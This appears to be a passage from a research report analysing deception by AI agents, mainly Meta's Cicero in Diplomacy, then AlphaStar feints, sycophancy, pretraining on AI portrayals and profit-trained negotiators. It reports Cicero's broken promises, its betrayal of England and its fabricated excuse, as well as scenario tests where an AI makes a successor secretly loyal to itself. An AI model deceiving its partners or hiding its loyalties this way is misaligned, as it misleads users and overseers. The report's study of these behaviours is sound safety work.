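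A promise has only a weak hold on Cicero's own moves. To choose a move, Cicero adds two numbers: the score it expects from the move, and λ times the logarithm of the probability that a person who had held the same conversations would make it. Here λ is 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised peace, and the imitation model considers keeping the peace 100 times as likely as attacking. The promise is then worth 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014, on a scale where the seven players' scores add up to 1. If attacking would raise Cicero's expected score by 2 percentage points, it attacks. DeepMind's conditional deviators broke a contract for any gain at all, so Cicero is only a little more faithful than they were. (It uses a larger λ on the first turn.)

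### Training for truthful messages

The dialogue model needed examples of messages labeled with intents to learn to follow an intent. The human records contain only messages and final orders, which don't always match. If a player wrote "I'll support you" and then attacked, pairing the message with the attack would teach the model to offer support when its intent is to attack.

The developers therefore trained another model to infer which moves a message was about. To train it on honest players, they scored each turn by how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The resulting model labelled the messages in the full dataset. To make it treat each message as truthful, they added lines to the conversation in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders.

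*AI Deception* states that Meta trained Cicero on a "truthful" subset of the data, but it was the labelling model that Meta trained on that subset. The dialogue model also learned from human lies, with labels that treated them as sincere, so a false offer of support carried the label "support". This should teach the model to write messages that match its intent, as long as the intent is Cicero's real plan, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the excuses and reassurances that liars use.

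An ablation suggests that the intents helped keep messages consistent with Cicero's plan. Two expert players judged messages written for 126 situations, without knowing which version of the model had written each one. When the model's input was the game alone, 83% of its messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 93% when the input also included an intent. The experts had picked the situations because they were interesting, so the remaining 7% may not be typical. The messages also hadn't yet gone through the filters.

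Three features of the intent leave room for misleading messages. First, Cicero asks for the moves that would help it most, out of those the recipient might plausibly make. Second, the moves listed for later turns come from a model that predicts what people would do, not from the planner, so Cicero can make a promise about next year without having planned to keep it. Third, hostile intents are unlike most of those in the dialogue model's training data because, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, people who are about to attack somebody rarely tell them so. When Cicero writes to a player it is about to attack, the model may therefore produce a friendlier message than the intent calls for.

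### What the filters remove

One filter is meant to remove drafts that contradict Cicero's plan. It uses an imitation model to estimate how likely the planned move would seem before and after the message, and removes the draft if the probability falls too far. For example, it should remove "I won't attack you" when Cicero is about to attack. The developers calibrated the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero played against people. Annotators had found 20 messages that didn't match the plan. The filter caught 65% of them but also removed 24% of the other messages.

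Cicero's value-based filter predicts, for each of eight draft messages, how the recipient would respond and what Cicero's planned move would then be worth. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and picks at random from the other five. The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

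The filter mainly exists to withhold truths that would hurt Cicero's position, which is different from lying. If Cicero warns Italy of an attack on Venice, Italy will defend Venice. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are going to play rock.

Cicero's message filter is much weaker than the planner in Facebook's bargaining agent, though Meta makes them sound alike by saying in its public summary that Cicero filters messages partly to "maximize value". The planner can make a rare kind of message ten times as common by choosing the best of ten drafts, while Cicero's filter, which drops three drafts of eight, can make it at most 1.6 times as common.

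The two filters should push Cicero toward vagueness when it plans to attack the person it is writing to. The value-based filter tends to remove warnings of the attack, and the other filter removes denials. But if the other filter misses a denial, the value-based filter will probably favour it, because a neighbour who believes the denial will defend less. This seems the most likely way for Cicero's design to select a lie for its effect. The developers reported how often they preferred the drafts that passed the value-based filter, but not how often those drafts were false.

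### The league results and the claim of honesty

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. No player said during a game that they suspected they were playing a program, although one did afterwards.

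Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *AI Deception* quotes a stronger claim by Mike Lewis, one of the developers, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

### The audit

Park and colleagues checked these claims against transcripts of Cicero's games and published several exchanges that seem to contradict them.

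In the most serious case, Cicero was playing France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, which lies beside England. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after it had planned the betrayal with Germany.

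The order of events shows that Cicero told England one thing and Germany another. It is less clear whether its planner intended to betray England at the time, because the agreement with Germany was also only a message. The message to England was a lie if the intent behind it already included a move against England. But the planner chooses moves only for the current turn, and Cicero has no model of how a conversation affects a relationship over the rest of the game. Cicero could therefore plan to attack England that turn, but not to form an alliance and betray its ally several turns later.

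Imitation could produce the whole sequence. The dialogue model's input included the conversation with Germany when it wrote to England. Human players who have just agreed to attack England presumably tend to reassure England next, and a model that predicts their messages would learn to do the same. This would produce the double-dealing in the right order even though no part of Cicero had calculated why it was useful. The value-based filter may also have contributed, if it rejected drafts that would have put England on its guard. Either way, the promise was misleading, because it gave England a false belief that benefited Cicero.

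In a second exchange, Cicero, again playing France, agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of armies, and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan is a good explanation here. Cicero re-plans after every message, so it could have planned to respect the zone when it agreed, then found a better move. Nothing in its design makes it tell England about the change. Alternatively, the dialogue model may have copied a friendly reply while the planner was already considering other moves.

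In the third case, Cicero, playing Austria, had a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia and attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take some safe gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The attack must have come from the planner, because it chooses the moves. The planner may have chosen the attack before or after the agreement.

Cicero's explanation is harder to trace. The planner predicts what other players will do, so it may have predicted a Russian attack. But the dialogue model doesn't receive those predictions. It receives only one set of moves for each of the two players in the conversation, which Bakhtin and colleagues say limits Cicero's ability to explain its actions. The model most likely wrote what people write when asked about a betrayal. The excuse was true if the planner happened to have predicted a Russian attack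 and false if it had predicted peace, but the dialogue model had no information about which was the case.

In the last case, a player asked Cicero where it had been during the outage, and it gave the girlfriend excuse. Brown and colleagues had already noticed that the dialogue model invented details about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website, because people often discuss these things and the model has no information about them. To reduce this, they blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but this did not prevent the girlfriend excuse.

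Park and colleagues call the message a lie, but in the sense used here it is closer to a fabrication, because Cicero's inputs contained no information about the outage or a girlfriend that the message could contradict. It is the audit's clearest example of human chat copied without a strategic purpose, even if it happened to make Cicero seem more human.

The audit proves that Cicero sometimes misled people and broke promises. It can't establish how often, because Park and colleagues selected a few exchanges from games in which Cicero sent thousands of messages. They say that Cicero "systematically" betrayed its allies, but they would need to count the betrayals to support that claim.

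### The logs that would settle it

Cicero's internal records could answer most of the questions that the transcripts leave open.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The intent behind each message | Whether the message contradicted Cicero's plan when it was sent |
| Every later intent until the end of the turn | When the plan changed, and after which message |
| The planner's predictions for the other players | Whether Cicero had expected Russia to attack |
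| All the drafts, with their scores from each filter | Whether the value-based filter favoured a false draft over an honest one |

The first record, the intent, matters most for judging the promise to England. The message was a lie if the intent showed an attack, but if it showed French fleets helping England, the decision to betray England came later. The drafts would help to explain a lie. If seven of the eight were friendly, the lie would have come mostly from the dialogue model rather than the filter. If only two were friendly and the filter removed three warnings, planning would have contributed too.

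Meta has released Cicero's code, so researchers could also replay such situations with the value-based filter switched off and count how often Cicero still sends the reassurance.

### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, with two to four people in each game and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The human players knew that some of their opponents were programs. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

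To find broken promises, the researchers had annotators translate 8,878 snippets of *Diplomacy* conversation into a formal notation that records who will do what to whom. They then trained a program on these translations and used it to extract the moves that each player had promised, including moves that someone else suggested and the player agreed to. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then orders its fleet to Norway, the program records a broken promise.

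| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken promises | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, people broke their promises about twice as often as Cicero did, but each copy of Cicero wrote about twice as many messages as each person. As a result, each copy of Cicero had about 1.3 flagged promises per game and each person about 1.4. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero, which is true per message, but the difference per game is very small.

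The detector also makes many mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed that 20 of those were deceptive. It missed eight other deceptive messages. If it makes the same errors on people's messages as on Cicero's, the true rates are about 0.5% for Cicero's messages to people and 1.1% for people's messages to each other. The comparison would change if, for example, Cicero's messages were easier for the program to translate.

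More importantly, the detector covers only promises about specific moves. It can't detect a false offer of alliance, and it checks no further back than the previous message. It would probably have missed Cicero's promise to defend England. The players marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, more than four times the number of broken promises the detector found in those messages, which suggests how much it leaves out. Cicero couldn't label its own lies, so there is no matching figure for it.

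The detector doesn't separate lies from changes of plan. Wongkamjan and colleagues count both as deception because both leave the other player with a false belief. They stored 2,632 intents from Cicero but used them to study persuasion. Comparing each of the 53 broken promises with the intent behind it would have shown how many were false from the start.

The contradiction filter's performance gives a rough idea of what that comparison might find. Before filtering, about 2% of the early version's messages contradicted its plan. A filter that catches 65% of these and removes 24% of the rest would leave about 0.9%. Such slips could account for all of Cicero's flagged promises, even if it never deliberately chose to lie. But the 0.9% estimate and the rate of flagged promises come from different versions and measures, and some of the broken promises must also be due to re-planning.

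People suspected Cicero of lying far more often than its record justified. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, and spotted five of the 45 that people told each other. They may have suspected Cicero more because they distrusted programs, or because its messages were confusing rather than false.

### Winning with tactics

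To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter provisional orders before each round of negotiation. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient's final orders included the suggested move but the provisional orders did not. For Cicero, they used its intents instead. About 8% of messages from both people and Cicero were attempts to persuade.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
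|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero was half as persuasive as people were with each other, but it won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. On average, it finished with more supply centres than people did in all seven starting positions. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

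Wongkamjan and colleagues then had Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three copies used ordinary English. In another third, the copies received only the information about moves, and in the rest, the program replaced the messages with random ones from old games. Neither kind of meaningful message did significantly better than random ones. The better of the two gained 0.2 supply centres, which is within the margin of error, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

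This is good evidence that Cicero's strength is mainly tactical. It casts doubt on how much Cicero owed to lying, though it doesn't prove that talking is useless against people, who respond to messages differently from Cicero. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero to an overwhelming victory in the game with the fake alliance, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The deception may well have helped, but Cicero also wins easily when its messages have little effect, so the size of the victory isn't evidence that the lies caused it.

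### Using Cicero to spot a lie

The network that estimates how well each player is doing can also estimate whether a lie would pay. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used it to build a detector for offers that are too good to be true. Suppose Austria asks Italy for help and promises something in return. The detector calculates three numbers:

- The bait is what Italy would gain by helping, if Austria keeps its promise.
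- The switch is what Italy would lose if it helps and Austria does something else instead.
- The edge is what Austria would gain from Italy's help while doing that other thing.

For example, if Austria keeps its promise, Italy can expect 18% of the final score by helping and 15% by following its own plan, so the bait is 3 points. If Italy helps and Austria betrays it, Italy can expect only 10%, so the switch is 8 points. Austria, if it betrays Italy, can expect 20% with Italy's help and 16% without it, so the edge is 4 points. A small neural network then flags the message or passes it, based on these numbers and the message's wording.

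The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had labelled 80 of the messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, 41 of which contained no proposal that the program could extract. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, directly, it flagged almost half of the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

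Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran the detector on a much larger collection that included messages from both people and Cicero. The detector flagged 1.4% of a sample, and human reviewers, who compared the promises with the orders, agreed with 73% of its decisions. They don't report separate figures for Cicero, so these results don't show how often Cicero lied.

The detector does clarify what Cicero's design leaves out. Cicero requests the move that most helps its own plan, which is much the same as looking for the largest edge. A planner built to lie would also search for the most attractive false promise to go with the request. Cicero's planner never does this second search and passes along the move it actually plans to make, even though the network it relies on could have worked out which lies would help.

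The same three numbers could help explain why Cicero broke promises. If most broken promises came from errors in the dialogue model, they should be about as common when a betrayal gains nothing as when it gains a lot. If most came from changes of plan, they should cluster where switching plans gains a lot. A cluster of messages that were already false when Cicero sent them would suggest that the value-based filter was the cause.

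### Was Cicero honest?

Most of Meta's defence of Cicero is in the original paper, which came out before the audit. The developers gave the dialogue model Cicero's real plan, although they knew this could reveal its attacks, and added a filter to catch contradictions. They admitted that some got through. The low rate of broken promises in the 24 games supports their description of Cicero as "largely honest", at least about specific moves.

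Lewis's claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab an ally is much harder to defend. The claim is roughly true if it means that the planner didn't make promises in order to break them. But the planner could choose to attack an ally even when the promise of peace was in its inputs. It predicted the ally's moves partly from their conversation, so an attack looked more attractive if the ally seemed to trust Cicero and left a border open. Such an attack is an intentional backstab by Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intent.

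Another objection to the audit is that *Diplomacy* allows lying. The rules make all agreements non-binding, and Wongkamjan and colleagues consider deception necessary both for mastering the game and for enjoying it. This is a good answer to the claim that Cicero cheated its opponents by breaking promises, but not to Park and colleagues' main point, that the developers said Cicero was honest and the transcripts show it misleading people.

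The objection is also weaker for the girlfriend excuse, because *Diplomacy* players expect lies about armies but not necessarily about whether their opponent is human. Meta chose not to tell them during the games that one of the players was a program. Brown and colleagues explain that players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify the program to attack it, and say that the researchers informed everyone afterwards.

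*AI Deception* discusses Cicero among systems that learned to deceive while reward learning trained them to win. This is mostly wrong as a description of Cicero's messages. Reward learning shaped how Cicero judged positions and moves, but its dialogue model learned to write by imitating people. Rewards could affect Cicero's honesty only indirectly, by leading the planner to break a promise or the value-based filter to select one draft over another. Retraining the planner with a different score might therefore change which allies Cicero attacks and how often, but it would not prevent false claims like the one about having a girlfriend.

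## How often people lie in the data, and what copying them produces

Some of Cicero's lies may simply be copies of human ones. How many of them copying can explain depends on how often people lie.

### Players who labelled their own lies

Transcripts can't show how often people lie, because only the sender knows whether an offer was sincere. For their paper *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) therefore asked the players. Their dataset, called *Diplomacy*, covers 12 games in which the sender of each message marked it as true or false and the recipient marked whether they believed it.

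In one of these games, Russia opens by proposing an alliance to Turkey. Turkey likes the idea and suggests that both keep out of the Black Sea, and Russia agrees. Russia marked both of its messages as lies, but Turkey marked them as true. By the autumn of the next game year, Turkey is asking Russia to withdraw a fleet from the Black Sea. Russia eventually apologises for "stabbing" Turkey and says it was a hard choice.

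The 12 games contain 17,289 messages, of which Wongkamjan and colleagues count 842 (4.9%) as lies. Removing such lies from a training set is difficult because they are hard to spot. People in the later games with Cicero caught about 11% of each other's lies, and a neural network from the original study caught 17% of those it was tested on.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also sorted the lies by keyword:

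| Kind of lie | Keywords | Number |
|---|---|---|
| About moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | none of these | 459 |

The categories add up to 824, so 18 lies are missing. The method is crude. One message in the "withheld information" group begins "Not sure what your plan is" but then lists exactly which cities the sender is defending. Still, the table shows that only about a third of the lies mention moves. Some, such as "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry", have little to do with the board.

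The 4.9% rate depends on who was playing, what they were willing to admit, and whom they were writing to. In the games with Cicero, where people knew that some of their opponents were programs, they marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies but only about 2% of their messages to each other.

### What the rate predicts

A perfect copy of these players would lie in about 5% of its messages, with lies about moves making up about 1.7% of all messages. In the games with Cicero, the detected rate of broken promises between people was close to 1.7%, and Cicero's own rate was only about half as high. Cicero's overall rate is therefore no evidence that planning or reward made it break more promises than copying would, although Meta's filters may have hidden an increase by removing other false messages.

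An agent that copies people faithfully can still lie more often than they do if it is more often in situations where people lie. Suppose that people lie in 20% of their messages to a player they are about to attack and in 2% of the rest. If one message in six goes to such a player, they lie in 5% of messages overall. An agent that lies at the same rate as people in each situation but attacks twice as often would send one message in three to a player it is about to attack, so it would lie in 8% of messages overall. A fair comparison has to match the situations, and none of the published counts for Cicero do this.

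A program can also produce falsehoods by copying people who told the truth, and the human lying rate doesn't limit falsehoods of this kind. In the game between Russia and Turkey, Russia writes that it has "been away from the game for a while" and later that Turkey is usually its favourite country to play. The player marked both messages as true. The same sentences would probably be false if a program wrote them, because a program doesn't take a break from the game or have a favourite country. Cicero's girlfriend message could easily have come about this way. Removing every lie from the training data would leave the honest excuses in place, and the model would still copy them.

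### Promises broken by accident

A program that copies human players can also break promises that nobody meant to break. A person who decides to attack a neighbour usually chooses both words and moves to suit that decision, but the decision itself isn't in the record. If the program copies the words and moves separately, it loses the connection between them.

Suppose 100 people are in the same position (the numbers here are invented). Eighty plan to leave a neighbour alone, and 60 of them promise peace. The other 20 plan to attack, and only two of them promise peace. A program then copies the group with one model for messages and another for moves, and neither model receives the other's output. The message model promises peace 62% of the time and the move model attacks 20% of the time, which are the same rates as in the group.

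| | People | Program with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Promises peace and keeps it | 60 | 49.6 |
| Promises peace and attacks | 2 | 12.4 |
| Stays silent and leaves the neighbour alone | 20 | 30.4 |
| Stays silent and attacks | 18 | 7.6 |

People break 2 of their 62 promises, or about 3%. The program breaks 20% of its promises, although each of its models is a perfect copy.

Designers can fix this without giving the program a hidden intention. If the move model takes the message as an input, it can learn that people who promise peace attack only 2 times in 62, and the program's rate of attacking after such a promise falls back to 3%. If the message has no effect on the move half the time, the rate is about 12%. The problem returns if designers replace the move model with a planner that attacks whenever attacking looks good, because the promises will still sound like those of people who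 mostly kept their word, while the planner will choose the moves.

Cicero showed a similar gap when its dialogue model wrote messages without the planned moves. Most of the extra mismatches between messages and moves were probably accidental, because the model couldn't deliberately contradict moves it hadn't been given.

Accidental mismatches between message and action go in both directions, unlike lies chosen for gain. In the example, people who stay silent attack 47% of the time, so silence is a useful warning. The program attacks after only 20% of its silences, so it often alarms neighbours it is going to leave alone, and gains nothing by it. An agent that chose its mismatches for gain would break many promises of peace and cause few false alarms.

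When a lie is chosen for gain, the liar should also stand to gain from the other player's help. In one message from the human games, Austria offers to support an attack on Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria, then doesn't support the attack. A planner's lies should be most common when the "edge", the liar's gain from that help, is large.

Lies an agent copies from people are hard to tell apart from lies it chooses for advantage, because an agent that imitates people well will also lie more when the advantage is large. It should also copy people's pointless lies, such as claiming to be new to the game. An investigator would need to plot the lying rate against the size of the advantage for both people and the agent. If the agent's rate rises more steeply, copying is probably not the only cause.

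### AlphaStar's feints

The same question arises with nonverbal deception in *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. A "fog of war" hides what happens away from a player's own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned first from recordings of human games and then from rewards in a league of competing agents. *AI Deception* reports that AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction without intending to attack there.

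Human players feint too, so AlphaStar could have copied the trick from the recordings. It could also have discovered it in the league, as DeepNash learned to bluff in *Stratego* without any human games. Or it could have copied an occasional feint and then feinted more often because feinting helped it win.

To separate these explanations, researchers could count feints in three networks: one trained only on the recordings, the finished AlphaStar, and one trained by reward from random play. If the first feints as often as the second, copying is enough to explain the behaviour. If feints are rare in the first and common in the second, league training explains the increase. The third network would show whether reward alone can produce feints, but not whether it did so in AlphaStar. An ablation that measures only win rates can't separate the explanations, because human data could make an agent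 stronger for many reasons unrelated to feints.

*AI Deception* bases the claim on a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper and doesn't give counts of this kind. It presents the feints as something AlphaStar learned, without separating the two stages of training. It also says AlphaStar's deceptive abilities helped it beat 99.8% of active human players, but a win rate doesn't show how much the feints contributed.

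Identifying a feint takes care because an army that turns back may have been making a real attack that went badly. An experimenter could check by replaying the position against a defender who doesn't react. If the army attacks anyway, the move was probably not a feint. The most natural guess is that the feint came from human players and survived league training because it worked.

### False answers and dishonest characters

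Language models copy a far wider range of people than just game players, including many who are wrong. In 2021, researchers introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer incorrectly. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. *AI Deception* gives the example of a model repeating the claim that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis.

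*AI Deception* counts such answers as deception, because its definition covers any system that regularly produces false beliefs while optimising for something other than truth, in this case matching human text. Under this report's definition they are only errors, because the model gains nothing when somebody believes them. *AI Deception* also cites a finding that models give more of these wrong answers to users who appear less educated. This looks more strategic, since the answer depends on the listener, but a model could also learn the pattern by copying conversations, because people who hold a misconception often discuss it with others who share it.

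A model may also give dishonest answers because it is playing a role. A model trained to continue text has to write convincingly for many kinds of character. The most likely next line is a con if the text so far presents the speaker as a con artist, or a denial if it presents the speaker as the impostor in a game of *Among Us*.

On this account, imitation alone can produce a lie that is well timed, suited to its listener and useful to the character, even though nobody rewarded the model for reaching the character's goals. The training data includes many impostors, in stories and transcripts, who lie when it helps them. A lie's usefulness is therefore much weaker evidence of reward learning or planning in a language model than in an agent like DeepNash.

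The account is hard to test by observing a finished model, because nearly any answer fits some character. But if a model answers as it expects an AI assistant to answer, then changing what it reads about AI during training should change its behaviour.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this prediction by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9.3% of the documents in the main training set. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents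 described AI systems that behaved badly, and the other's described AI systems that faced the same temptations and behaved well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make the successor loyal to itself while making it look obedient to its testers. The researchers had written synthetic documents about 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 out of the training text.

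| What the model read | Chose the bad action, scenarios covered by the documents | Chose the bad action, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to scenarios they didn't cover. The effect of the bad examples is much less clear. It was a rise from only 45% to 51%, and it didn't extend to the other scenarios. A model choosing at random would score about 50%, so the rise could mean that the model's choices became less consistent, not that it developed a bias towards bad behaviour.

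Post-training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. The researchers trained all four models on the same example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up slightly better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the original training, the harm survived post-training.

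They also tried fiction, which is closer to role play. One set of stories consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. Another followed virtuous characters of an invented kind. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents about high-stakes choices. A model trained on the second set did behave better than the ordinary model when told that it was one of those characters, which would fit the role-play account. But all the models in this comparison had also been trained on text with AI discussion removed, and that alone improves the score.

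Tice and colleagues' experiment shows that descriptions of AI in training text can change a model's choices without any reward for those choices, but it doesn't show deception for gain in a game. Deception was one of several topics tested, along with seeking power and avoiding shutdown. In the deception scenarios, the model chose between two written options, one of them deceptive, and had nobody to deceive. The researchers used this format because models of this size can't carry out long tasks. They also trained only one model on each mixture of text, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

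*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a similar imbalance between good and bad examples. It comes closer to deception for gain because it measures lies that models tell when they have an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The researchers further trained several existing models to imitate selected answers. Imitating answers that favoured a company didn't significantly increase lying, while imitating the most honest of several candidate answers significantly reduced it. The training was light and the samples were small, so the study could have missed a modest increase from the answers that favoured a company.

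### Before and after post-training

Language models trained only to predict text come closest to pure imitation. Comparing such a model with its released version shows which behaviors were present before post-training, but not which part of post-training caused a change.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with and without post-training. When a prompt states a wrong answer to a question, the model often repeats it. The paper traces this to particular attention heads, small parts of the network that carry information from one word to another, and finds the same mechanism in both versions. The heads that retrieve an answer hardly differed, with average effects of 0.118 and 0.117 for the ten strongest. Post-training mainly strengthened the heads that carry the stated opinion.

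The model therefore learned to agree with wrong answers by imitating people, and post-training made it do so more often, much as reward multiplies the human rate in the formula that combines imitation and reward. But agreeing with a wrong answer is only a false statement. Misleading people served no goal of the model's own, though post-training may well have rewarded agreement because people like it.

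Abdulhai and colleagues' dialogue experiments come closer to deception for gain, because the speaker has a goal. Besides the game with books, hats and balls, they set up three tasks in which one model tries to persuade another. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist encourages a patient to live more healthily, and a charity worker asks for a donation. The model was not instructed to deceive in any of the conversations compared here. The table gives their belief-based measure of deception, where higher numbers mean more misleading conversations.

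| Task | Smaller Llama 3.1, before → after post-training | Larger Llama 3.1, before → after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

Post-training made both models less misleading about nutrition and charity but more misleading about houses. If a score of 0.5 means no change in the listener's beliefs, the larger model informed house buyers before post-training and misled them afterwards. In one published conversation from this task, the seller describes a small house as "quite spacious".

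The charity scores show that a model can mislead its listener before any post-training. The model may be imitating fundraisers who exaggerate, or it may have lost track of the facts in its instructions. The scores don't show which, because they measure what the listener ends up believing, not why the speaker said it.

The house-viewing result is the best evidence here for deception that serves a goal, because a buyer who believes the house is large is more likely to come to a viewing. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models without post-training couldn't fully engage with the strategic side of the task. Post-training may therefore have made the larger model better at playing a salesman, a role already present in its training text, without rewarding it for making sales.

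## Training language models for profit or victory: does lying increase?

Researchers can separate the effect of reward from the rest of post-training by training a finished model further for profit or victory, then comparing the two versions on the same task. Several groups ran roughly this experiment in 2025 and 2026. Their models usually got better at what they were rewarded for, but the groups disagree about whether the models also became less honest.

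### Rewarding a bargainer for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, built a haggling game in which a buyer and a seller negotiate over something cheap, such as a kilogram of rice. Each player's limit is the price it could get on the open market instead. The buyer's limit is always higher than the seller's, so some price suits both. In each round, both players name a price and write a message at the same time. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint. If they run out of rounds, neither earns anything.

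The researchers also varied what the players knew. In some games both players knew both limits, in others only one did, and in the rest each knew its own limit and the range the other's was drawn from.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, as a buyer, as a seller, or as both. The reward was the trained player's share of the gap between the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum, or zero if there was no deal. For example, if the minimum is $1.50, the maximum is $2.50 and the agreed price is $1.90, the buyer's reward is 0.6. Honesty was not part of the reward. At each training step, the model played 64 scenarios 16 times each, and the algorithm made the more profitable attempts in each scenario more likely. A weak penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original behavior.

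GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, was then given the transcripts and both limits, and rated honesty from 0 to 4. A player scores 0 for an outright lie about its limit, 1 for claims that are misleading but technically true, 2 for keeping quiet about its limit without misleading anyone, and 3 or 4 for increasing openness.

The researchers tested the trained and untrained models on the same scenarios, about 320 per condition. They trained with two algorithms, GRPO and a variant called CISPO. The price shifts below are shares of the gap between the limits, and every figure is a change from the untrained model.

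| Trained player | Algorithm | Price, when only the trained player knows both limits | Its honesty in those games | Its honesty when neither knows the other's limit | Untrained opponent's honesty when neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 | −0.85 | +0.20 |

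When the limits were a dollar apart, the trained buyers paid about 45 cents less than before. The trained sellers got 35 to 47 cents more, and their honesty scores fell further than the buyers' did.

The last column is a check, because nobody had trained those opponents. Only two of its four changes can be distinguished from chance, but those two show that an unchanged model's honesty score can move by 0.1 or 0.2 just because its partner plays differently. The model may be reacting to its partner, or the judge may be rating each player by comparison with the other. Most of the trained players' drops are much larger than that. The CISPO buyer's drop is only 0.20, however, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat GRPO as the cleaner evidence about buyers.

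The CISPO seller, which the judge rated least honest, pushed prices so high that the average deal was slightly above the buyer's limit. Untrained buyers had been getting 63% of the gap, but now they did slightly worse than if they had walked away and bought on the open market. The seller's agreement rate also fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller, and its reported profit gain was smaller (0.18 against 0.31).

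When the model trained in both roles at once, the price in most conditions moved toward the seller, by up to 0.23, rather than settling at an even split. The seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. Deals also failed more often, which is the only way to reduce the players' combined welfare in this game because every deal creates the same total benefit. The main text of *Used Car Salesbots?* puts the welfare loss from self-play at up to 0.14 of the available gap, but the detailed results give that figure for the jointly trained model selling to an untrained buyer. When the model played itself, the loss was about 0.08 at most.

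### Tougher offers or more lies?

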